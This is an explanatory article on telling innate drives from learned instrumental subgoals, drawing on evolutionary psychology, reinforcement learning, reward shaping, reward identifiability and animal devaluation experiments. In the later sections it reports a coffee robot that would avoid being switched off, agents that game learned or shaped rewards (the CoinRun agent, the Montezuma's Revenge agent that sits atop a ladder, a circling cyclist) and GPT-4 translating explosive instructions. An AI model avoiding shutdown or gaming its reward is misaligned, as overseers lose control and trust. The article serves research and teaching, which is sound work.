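# Distinguishing innate drives from learned instrumental subgoals in agents

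## What separates a built-in drive from a learned means

An innate drive is a motivation whose reward or urge is in place before an agent learns anything, because evolution or a designer put it there. A learned means is something an agent pursues because it has learned or worked out that doing so leads to something else it wants. Writers on artificial intelligence usually call this an "instrumental subgoal". Hunger is an innate drive, and wanting one's car keys is a learned means. Curiosity, play, the pursuit of status and self-preservation are harder to classify. Psychologists were arguing about curiosity in these terms in the 1950s, and artificial intelligence researchers now have a similar argument about machines.

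A kitten pouncing on a piece of string makes a good first case. People watching it tend to say that it does this in order to hunt later, and the sentence can mean two quite different things. It can be a claim about cats in the past: kittens that pounced grew into better hunters and left more kittens, so pouncing spread. Or it can be a claim about this kitten, on this carpet, which has hunting in view or has at least learned that pouncing leads to food. The claim about the past could hold for a kitten that has never met a mouse and has no idea that it will grow up. The claim about the present needs something in the kitten's head that links pouncing to a payoff, and that would change if the link broke. ("It pounces because pouncing is fun" is a further answer, and it sits comfortably with the claim about the past.)

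### Selection across generations, learning within one life

Natural selection and learning both keep what worked and drop what did not. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) gives the standard account of selection. Random changes now and then alter an organism's design, designs that cause more copies of themselves replace the alternatives, and useful features accumulate over generations. These features are adaptations, traits that exist because they helped ancestors reproduce, whether or not they help now. Learning happens within one life, as an animal becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by something good and less likely to repeat those followed by something bad.

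Selection favors drives that lead to more offspring, whether the animal's own or its relatives', while learning favors behavior whose results the animal's nervous system registers as rewarding. Selection also takes many generations, so a squirrel can't inherit the location of this year's nuts, though it can learn it. But no squirrel will discover by trial and error that eating a nut today leads to more young next year.

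Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, describes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) how evolved drives and learned behaviour fit together. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, which helps it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. No brain before the hominids could reason through that chain. Instead, animals evolved a reward signal much closer to the behaviour. An apple tastes good, and the brain only has to learn how to get more apples.

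Biologists accordingly separate ultimate explanations from proximate ones. An ultimate explanation cites the advantage that spread a behaviour through an ancestral population. A proximate explanation cites whatever produces the behaviour now, such as a hormone, a reward signal, a memory or a plan. They answer different questions, and both can be right about the same act. (The word "ultimate" is unlucky. It does not mean that the evolutionary answer is the animal's real or deepest motive.)

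Tooby and Cosmides conclude that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", where fitness means success in passing on one's genes. They argue that selection built mechanisms that respond to the surroundings they meet, and that nothing further adjusts the behaviour to serve reproduction in the case at hand. They allow that some evolved mechanisms probably do pursue goals, but goals of the kind "stay warm" or "protect your infant". Their example is a woman called Susan, who is salting her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt raises Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask which salt-preference mechanism she inherited, if any, and how well it matched the body's need for salt and the supply of it in the Pleistocene. Their answer could explain her behaviour even if the salt does her no good now.

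Sex with contraception is the usual example, partly because people often raise it as an objection, asking why evolution would leave people trying to have fewer children than they could. Econlib (2010) quotes Robert Wright's reply in *The Moral Animal* that selection got people to reproduce mainly through a love of sex, followed by a love of the children who arrived nine months later. An overwhelming conscious desire for children did not have to come first. That worked until contraceptive technology arrived. If people valued sex only as a means to having children, it would lose its appeal once they had ruled out conception, but many couples use contraception and still want sex. *Thou Art Godshatter* says that brains do not check for reproductive effect before they grant the pleasure. People can still want children as well, and a couple trying for a baby may well be using sex as a means while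 also enjoying it.

In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that a designer's intention explains why a screwdriver exists, but the intention stays in the designer's mind. A Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Similarly, a robot with a built-in reward contains the reward but not what its designer hoped the reward would achieve.

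Tooby and Cosmides list Alexander and Turke as holding somewhat contrary views, and some researchers still preferred to treat individuals as striving for fitness. Those who accept adaptation-execution also disagree about whether a goal such as "maximize your fitness" could be built into an agent. Tooby and Cosmides think this is probably impossible in any computational system. Yudkowsky thinks it is possible in principle, because an agent that valued only reproduction and knew it would starve without food would eat for that reason and need no appetite. He argues that evolution never produced such an agent because it cannot rebuild a whole mind at once. On his account, reward signals came first, and when hominids began to reason about consequences, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had. Both sides agree that people did not in fact evolve as calculators of fitness.

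### Terminal and instrumental goals

Evolution's purposes are not automatically an agent's motives. A second distinction, between ends and means, applies within the agent's own motives. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, and therefore wants to get into the car, and so puts the car keys in a pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, the person takes the keys out again. The person no longer wants to get into the car or drive to the supermarket, but still wants chocolate.

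He also gives the idea a formal version. Let U(o) be how much the agent values an outcome o, and P(o | a) the probability it assigns to that outcome if it takes action a. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a), summed over all outcomes o.

Suppose a man's sister has a deadly pneumonia, and his utility function U assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. He believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it. U assigns no value to penicillin itself. He wants her to have it only because of his beliefs, P. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, even though what he wants for her would be the same.

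Strictly, this formula contains no instrumental goals, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental goals appear once the agent represents the chain of events. If some state B reliably leads to C, the agent can save computation by aiming at B. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value is only this computational shortcut, and a sensible agent discards it wherever B stops leading to C. For example, someone who wants to get into a car to drive it won't rip the door off with a steam shovel, because getting in that way doesn't serve the goal of driving.

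"Terminal" and "innate" are easy to confuse. A goal is terminal if the agent now pursues it for its own sake, and innate if the agent did not learn it. A sweet tooth is both. But an agent might learn a goal as a means to something else and later pursue it for its own sake, which would make the goal terminal but not innate.

### Where each one sits in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, gives these ideas fairly exact locations. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard picture. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning its situation so far as it can sense it, and it takes an action. Its policy is the rule by which it goes from states to actions. A number then comes back, the reward signal, and the reward function is the rule that assigns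 those numbers. The agent does not simply chase the next reward. It tries to maximise its return, the total still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps keeps about 35% of its weight, and one delayed by a hundred steps keeps less than 0.003%.

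Most such agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return they can expect from a given state or action. Suppose a cat gets a reward of 1 for eating. Before each meal it hears a car in the driveway, then footsteps in the hall, then the whir of the can opener, with one step between each event and the next, and the food comes one step after the whir. At first these sounds have no value to the cat. After enough meals, with γ still at 0.9, its estimates settle at 1 for the whir, 0.9 for the footsteps and 0.81 for the car. Barto explains that in one common class of methods, a rise in the predicted return acts as a reward. So if the cat finds that miaowing brings on the footsteps, it will learn to miaow before any food has appeared. Psychologists call a stimulus like the whir a secondary reinforcer, because it acquires its power to reinforce behavior from something else.

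If the household switches to dry food but still uses the opener for its own tins of beans, the whir continues without dinner following, and its value falls towards zero over the next few days. The reward for eating does not change. In its simplest form, the difference is that a built-in drive is an entry in the reward function, while a learned means has only an estimate in the value function, which is learned from experience and can be lost the same way.

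An animal's reward signal comes from its own nervous system. The "agent" in the diagrams is only the part of the animal that learns from that signal. Barto therefore warns against picturing reward as a treat that somebody hands over, as beginners often do. A kitten that pounces on string and gets nothing to eat may still be receiving reward.

In reinforcement learning, an agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on its present estimates, and explores when it tries something else to find out whether those estimates are right. A cat that always goes to the bowl it knows will never find the better one next door. Exploration can be a built-in drive, if a designer rewards the agent for novelty, or a learned means, if the agent works out for itself that exploring is worth the time. It is hard to tell which, because the two kinds of agent may behave in much the same way.

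Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like artificial intelligence safe, treats the reward function and the innate drives as the same thing. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that every human desire, including compassion and justice, comes directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on two old parts of the brain, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. As part of his case, he writes that if the reward for MuZero, a reinforcement-learning program, were fixed at zero, it would produce random outputs forever. He says this follows from how the algorithm works, and for this type of agent it is hard to dispute. A learned means gets its value from the reward it leads to, so without any reward the agent has no basis for valuing one.

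It is much less settled whether the brain is that type of agent. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns from scratch. He acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Tooby and Cosmides, would probably disagree strongly, because they think evolution also equipped people with specialised ways of thinking. On their view, much of what is innate lies outside anything resembling a reward function.

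Even in a simple artificial agent, a designer can also put something innate in the value function, by loading it with useful estimates before learning begins. A laboratory mouse pup that has never seen a bird runs from a bird-like shape the first time one comes at it. One correspondent, in an argument with Byrnes, read this as exactly such prior knowledge, but Byrnes prefers to think of separate machinery. A robot could learn by reinforcement but also have a small fixed module that takes over when the battery is nearly flat and drives the robot to its charger. Nobody would describe that module as prior knowledge inside the learning algorithm. Starting estimates, built-in rewards and reflexes all count as innate, but experience can overwrite the estimates, while the rewards and reflexes continue to operate.

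### Three explanations of the same behaviour

In that same argument Byrnes proposed a way of setting out the options. Suppose that most people do X, and that X tends to leave them better able to get what they want. He gives three possible explanations:

- (A) They have an innate drive to do X. His examples are sex and breathing.
- (B) They have done X before and learned from experience that it leads to good things, as with checking the weather forecast before going out.
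- (C) They have figured out indirectly that X leads to good things, by reasoning or from other people. Avoiding prison is the example, for those who have never been inside one.

In the previous section's terms, A comes from the reward function or other inborn machinery, B from a value function trained by the person's own experience, and C from a model of the world that lets a person foresee a result without having lived through it. Both B and C make X a learned means, but distinguishing them is useful in practice because they require different things of the agent. B requires a history in which X led to reward, while C requires an agent that can reason or has others to learn from, which is why newborns and simple animals are useful subjects. Byrnes lists five kinds of evidence that can help decide which explanation is right, from the behaviour of the very young to the brain circuits involved.

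Psychologists had a version of this dispute long before. In the 1940s and early 1950s, Clark Hull traced all behaviour to primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or to derivative drives that had gained their force through learning. Exploration was hard to explain this way. Nobody doubted that it helped animals survive. According to Barto, the dispute was over whether exploration was a learned means, which attracted an animal because it had earlier led that animal to things like food, or a built-in drive produced by evolution.

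Byrnes used fear of heights to illustrate the difference after Jessica Taylor suggested that boredom is instrumental to other human values and he asked what "instrumental" meant. He accepts that anyone with plans has a reason to stay back from a cliff edge, since a fatal fall would prevent them from carrying out those plans, but he denies that this reason accounts for the fear. He argues that people are born with the fear and would have it even if they had grown up somewhere it did them no good. Its usefulness helps explain why evolution produced people who have it. Someone standing on a glass floor over a gorge may feel the fear even when they are quite sure that the glass will hold and the fear is of no use to them.

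Taylor was not entirely persuaded. She replied that toddlers seem bad at not falling down stairs, that climbers must be using mechanical reasoning to work out which heights are dangerous, and that anyone who understands what walking requires could easily learn the danger. Byrnes answered that stairs do not present a sheer drop, and he admitted that he was unsure whether very young babies have the fear. The example is therefore more useful for illustrating the distinction than for explaining how children develop. If it turned out that people learn the fear from falls and near-falls, fear of heights would move to B and the distinction would still hold. Even if the fear appeared late, that would not show it was learned, since many inherited traits, such as beards, appear years after birth. A climber can also have both the inherited fear and the learned judgement.

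### Two common mistakes

The evolutionary function of a drive is not necessarily the agent's goal, though people who argue about motives often confuse the two. They say that parents love their children in order to spread their genes, or that a man drawn to a clear complexion is looking for fertility. A clear complexion may well have been a sign of fertility among his ancestors, but if he learns that the one he admires is make-up, he will probably go on liking it. If he were looking for fertility, learning this should make the complexion less attractive to him.

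A study of parental grief, cited by Yudkowsky, is some evidence against the idea that parental love serves an unconscious goal of having descendants. Unconscious goals may well exist, but they are still in a brain and should respond to the facts. The study found that grief for a child of a given age correlated more closely with the reproductive prospects of a child that age among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people, than with those of a child in modern Canada. A parent who was estimating future descendants, consciously or not, should be using the Canadian figures. The result fits an emotion that selection shaped long ago and that now operates without such estimates, though a single correlation can't support a whole theory of parental love.

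The opposite error is to treat a motive's usefulness as proof that it was learned for that reason. Curiosity, status and staying alive help with nearly any goal, but they could be useful whether they were learned or innate. Selection tends to give animals drives towards things that were useful in the past, while learning tends to produce habits and plans that are useful now. We would expect usefulness under A, B and C alike, so finding it barely changes their relative odds.

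A behaviour can be indispensable and still be only a means, so it is also a mistake to argue that an agent must have a separate drive to eat because it would otherwise starve. If the agent knows that it will starve without food and cares about something that starving would prevent, it will eat. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, where he points out that people don't need a terminal value for opening car doors to avoid being stuck outside the car.

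### Mixed cases, and how finely to describe them

Most interesting behaviour has more than one source. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, a teaching page on the philosophy of value, gives the example of a person who wants to own a dog both for its own sake and for company, so that the dog is an end and a means at once. Fear of snakes may instead combine an innate part with a learned one. Byrnes believes that the human brainstem contains a detector for things that slither like a snake, though he says that some of his account is opinion and not consensus. On his account, the detector turns the head, seizes the attention and speeds up the heart, and this arousal is not yet fear but makes fear very easy to learn. Taylor had heard, though she could not find the reference, that children do not start out afraid of snakes but soon learn to be if they see other people afraid of them,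 and that the same does not work with flowers. This would fit Byrnes's account. If that is right, the readiness is innate and the fear is learned, so "fear of snakes" does not belong wholly to either category.

Asking people about their motives does little to show which are built-in drives and which are learned means. English uses "want" for both the goal of saving a sister's life and the means of giving her penicillin, and Yudkowsky suspects that the brain does not distinguish them strongly either. People cannot list all their values and say where each one came from.

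Many disagreements go away once both sides describe the behaviour at the same level of detail. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. His hunger came from evolution, but he figured out the fridge himself. His behaviour belongs under A if it is described as eating when hungry, and under B or C if it is described as opening that particular door. Evidence about hunger can't change the second classification. Someone who says that eating is innate therefore doesn't contradict someone who says that going to the fridge is learned.

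A kitten chases small things that move in jerks, chases a particular piece of string, and sits in front of the drawer where the string is kept. These three behaviours may have different explanations. The kitten almost certainly learned to sit in front of the drawer, whether its pounce is innate or learned.

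## Why watching an agent is not enough to tell ends from means

Suppose a room contains a key and a locked door. An agent can take the key on its first step and open the door on its second, which ends the episode. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for opening the door and nothing for the key. Agent 2 gets 0.45 for taking the key and 0.5 for opening the door. Both discount later rewards by γ = 0.9 a step, so at the start they expect:

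agent 1: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

agent 2: 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9

Both agents take the key and open the door. Agent 1 has learned that the key is a means to opening the door, while agent 2 has a built-in reward for the key that makes up half of its expected reward. Someone could watch them for a year without finding out which was which. Adding a penalty for taking the key wouldn't help either, since each agent would accept any penalty up to 0.9.

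Agents can have different totals and still look the same to an observer who sees only which action they prefer. For example, an agent that finds the key unpleasant, at −0.5, will still pick it up for a door worth 1, because −0.5 + 0.9 is greater than zero.

### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Agent 2's rewards follow a method from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a paper on reward shaping, which means giving a learning program extra rewards along the way so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes two researchers who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified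 version, every step has a reward of -1, and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it steps forward and then back, and it can repeat this forever.

The remedy is to charge for going back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, whatever potentials the designer picks. To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting as usual:

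[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows. (If the episode ends, the final state has a potential of 0 by convention.) The extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

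In the key example, let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Taking the key then adds a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and opening the door subtracts 0.5 from the original reward of 1. The resulting rewards, 0.45 for the key and 0.5 for the door, are the ones agent 2 receives.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. According to the online chapter *Reward Shaping*, under a certain assumption about the environment's dynamics, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that always preserves the optimal policies.

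Watching agents while they are still learning may not reveal the difference either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares two programs that learn by estimating the return from each action in each state. One receives the shaping rewards. The other never does, but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, both make identical updates, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, they choose each action with the same probability. A built-in reward of this form and a built-in starting estimate therefore produce the same behaviour throughout learning, even though the reward keeps arriving and the estimate is set only once.

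### Breaking the link between the key and the door

Suppose an experimenter permanently bars the door and both agents learn this. Agent 1 now has no use for the key and stops taking keys if there is any penalty for doing so. Agent 2 still gets a reward of 0.45 for each key, so it keeps taking them as long as the penalty is below 0.45. Making the door open by itself on the second step, whether or not the agent has the key, gives the same result.

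This works only if agent 2 has just the two rewards. Full shaping applies to every possible move, including moves that an efficient agent never makes while the door works. A fully shaped agent loses 0.05 for every step it keeps holding the key, since 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. In front of a barred door, those losses have a discounted total of exactly 0.45, which cancels what the agent gained by taking the key. The table gives the penalty below which each agent would take the key.

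| | Door works | Door barred | Door opens by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fully shaped agent | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The fully shaped agent is a problem for defining a built-in drive as an entry in the reward function. The reward for taking the key is in its code before it learns anything, but no change to the room will make that reward show in its behaviour, because the agent always loses the same amount later. It seems more useful to say that an agent has a drive towards keys only if it keeps the reward when the key turns out to be useless.

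The practical rule is to change the environment so that the suspected means no longer leads to the suspected end, and see whether the agent still pursues the means. If we bar a door and the agent stops seeking its key, it wanted the key for the door. If the agent continues, its reason is less clear. It may like keys, have another door in mind, not know that the door is barred, or have come to value keys in a way that outlasts the original reason. Psychologists also break the link in the laboratory, for example by moving the water in a rat's maze, as Abel and Ho (2026) mention in *The syntax and semantics of goals*.

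### How much changing the environment can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked what an experimenter could learn by choosing the agent's environments. They set aside constant rewards, which fit any behaviour, and separate two sources of ambiguity among the rest. Some reward functions differ only in their units, as when every reward is doubled or increased by 3. No experiment can distinguish these, and none needs to. Other reward functions differ in substance but lead to the same behaviour in the environment being observed.

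Their maze example resembles the key and door. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, and when several paths are equally short, it takes one that passes through a square y. The square y may merely be on the way, or it may carry a small reward of its own. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding. Another maze shows how rewarding it is, because the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

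Amin and Singh can recover the whole reward function, up to its units, to any accuracy if they have complete freedom to set where each action leads. They first offer the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the candidates each time, until they find the best and the worst. They then offer it a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes roughly twenty environments. By contrast, when they simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards between 0 and 10, the best single-maze method of those they tried was still wrong by more than 5, on average, on its worst square.

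This doesn't contradict the shaping theorem, because Amin and Singh assume that reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, whereas a shaping reward also depends on the state it left. Their assumption rules out the fully shaped agent. They also assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment they give it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) allows rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and works out exactly which reward functions each kind of data leaves possible. If an agent always acts optimally in one known environment, its policy is compatible with every reward function that makes the same actions best, and there are very many of these.

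An agent's mistakes reduce this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that sometimes chooses worse actions, but less often the worse they are. In the standard "Boltzmann" version, the odds of one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their values), where β measures how reliable the agent is. Suppose β is 10 and an agent with the key can either open the door or wait a step. For agent 1, opening is worth 1 and waiting 0.9, so it opens the door at once about 73% of the time. For agent 2, they are worth 0.5 and 0.45, so it does so only about 62% of the time. An observer who knew that both agents erred in this way could tell them apart by how long they waited, without interfering with the door. The fully shaped agent would still match agent 1.

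Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited data from a Boltzmann agent cannot settle what potential-based shaping its reward function includes or how the reward for an action is divided among the action's possible results. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1 every time looks the same as one that gives 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The data also put no limit on the rewards for results that never occur in the environment. These gaps matter for predicting what the agent will do after a change, because wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old, Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function that fits all the old data can imply practically anything about the agent's behavior. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, but watching an agent use a working door rules out very little about what it would do if the door were barred.

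All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its wants into actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If the observer doesn't know how an agent errs, they can't tell what it wants from its lingering at the door. An agent that wants only the door, but grows careless once it has the key, could also open the door at once 62% of the time.

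Barring the door would rule out that alternative explanation but not all others. An agent that always picks the best action for a given reward function behaves just like one that always picks the worst action for the same function with its sign reversed. Agent 1 might hate open doors and always choose the action it likes least. This perverse description predicts the same behavior as the ordinary one in every environment, and it is hardly more complicated, since it differs by two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a preference for simple explanations won't settle such cases. People reject the perverse description because of a prior assumption about how agents work. Someone may be able to check that assumption in a program's code, but for an animal it has to come from elsewhere, and an experimenter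 who relies on it should say so.

### A causal definition of an instrumental goal

The example of the door that opens by itself is close to a formal test by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which defines what an agent intends by what would make its action pointless. In their first version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, but he would still burn it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to get the money, and destroying the car was a side effect.

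We can apply this to taking the key. If the door were sure to open anyway, leaving the key on the floor would be worth 0.9 to agent 1, the same as taking it. Agent 1 therefore takes the key to open the door. For agent 2, leaving the key would be worth only 0.45, so opening the door can't be its only reason for taking the key.

The definition alone doesn't separate means from ends. If either agent were guaranteed to get the key, it would have no reason to reach for it, so both agents intended to have it. Ward and colleagues want this result, because someone who intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it. Their coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before the coffee is ready, and it would skip any of these steps that was sure to happen without its help. To show that the key is only a means, one has to find a later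 outcome, such as the open door, and show that the agent would not need the key if that outcome were guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues also express this in diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. In agent 1's diagram, every path from the key to utility passes through the door, whereas agent 2's diagram has an arrow directly from the key to utility.

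Researchers can rarely inspect an agent's own picture of causes, so Ward and colleagues instead test whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right ran there every time, which was equally consistent with wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did stop heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. Anyone who inferred the first agent's motive from the goal its designers had set would have been wrong.

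The two versions of the definition agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so, which real systems may not do. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer more likely explanations. The word "C-4" may have helped the model identify the text, or shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Rats could mislead an experimenter in a similar way if the barrier across the door also frightened them.

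### When a reward function treats a means as an end

Telling ends from means also matters to anyone who builds an agent to pursue someone else's goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

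Even a small mistake here can do serious harm, because an assistant that rewards itself for Alice's means may act very differently from how she would. Marklund and colleagues give a simple example with three states. The common state has reward 0, the instrumental state, which leads to the terminal state, has reward −1, and the terminal state has a large reward M. In the first two, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε from the common state, but always succeeds from the instrumental state. After the terminal state, the agent returns to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always trying to move on.

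Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on then averages a reward of about 0.97 a step, because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Now suppose the reward function is right except that it assigns 5, a twentieth of M, to the stepping stone. Under this function, moving on averages about 1.03 a step and staying on the stepping stone gives 5, so the agent stays there for good. Its true reward is −1 a step, the worst any policy can achieve. Any value above 0.99 for the stepping stone, which is less than a hundredth of the terminal state's reward, would have had the same effect.

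Marklund and colleagues define the confusion exactly. A proxy reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its units, it equals

(1 − β) × the true reward + β × the value function,

where β here measures the degree of confusion and lies above 0 and at most 1. The stepping stone has a low reward but a very high value, because M is one step away. With the numbers above, a proxy with 3% value in the mixture already keeps the agent there. Their theorem states that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the outcome is the worst possible once M is large enough and ε small enough. The trouble comes from two features of the environment: the agent can't return often to the state that pays well, and it can remain as long as it likes in a state that only leads there.

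The shaping theorem helps explain what goes wrong. A designer can safely use the value function as a potential (Klassen's slides recommend an approximation to it) because the agent then gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it leaves. With the conflated reward, the agent gains reward again on every step it stays there.

Data on human choices can easily produce such a proxy. Researchers commonly show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and assume that they compare the rewards within the clips. People may also consider where each clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, and the clips are single steps from the same starting state that together connect all the states, unlimited data will produce the value function plus a constant instead of the reward. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this learned function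 ends up on the stepping stone.

The theorem about slight confusion applies only to that example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict to fit real cases exactly. But they point to a very similar case in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level. The learned reward function gave reward for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent climbed up and stayed there.

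## Testing whether a behaviour depends on its payoff

An experimenter can test whether an agent takes a key for what it unlocks by barring the door, so that the key no longer helps, or by spoiling whatever lies behind the door. Psychologists use both kinds of test on rats and pigeons. Their reasoning rests on an everyday account of purposeful action, in which someone wants an outcome and believes that the action will bring it about.

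In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend the criteria they proposed in 1990 for explaining an animal's action by a desire and a belief. They hold that such an explanation needs experimental evidence that a desire for the outcome and a belief about what causes it together produced the action. The action should therefore decline if the animal stops wanting the outcome, and also if the action stops causing it. An action that meets both criteria is "goal-directed", and its outcome is a represented end, meaning that the animal itself encodes the outcome and uses it to choose. A reflex that evolved in the wild will look just as sensible in that setting, so the experimenter has to arrange a situation in which the action no longer has its usual payoff.

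### Spoiling the outcome

Outcome devaluation makes an action's outcome worthless without changing the action itself. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the free food. A general loss of appetite should have affected both groups equally. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to its food pressed less than the controls. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

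The lever delivered nothing during that test. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat that didn't know what the lever produced could have pressed it, got a nasty pellet and pressed less next time, which would only show that it was learning something new about pressing. Because the lever was disconnected, the rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately: that this lever brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad.

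Delivering the reward during the test can change the result. *Stimulus control of habits* reports on rats that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets after injections of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. When pressing the lever produced no pellets, they pressed as much as rats that had received a harmless injection. Once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less. An experimenter who ran only the rewarded test would have wrongly concluded that the rats were pressing to get pellets.

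Experimenters can also lower a food's value for a while without making the rat ill, by letting it eat its fill of that food. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats got an hour of unlimited access to one type of pellet, then five minutes with a lever that delivered no food, then 25 minutes with a lever that did. On another day they repeated this with the other type of pellet. The test without food has to be short because rats eventually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing, even if they still value the food. Experimenters can also offer two levers that earn different foods, so that each rat serves as its own comparison. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats tested this way pressed less on the lever for the food they had just filled up on.

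A rat working for food can still fail the test if it hasn't learned that the food has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which this earned sugar water, eight rats were immediately injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight were injected six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar water. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as much.

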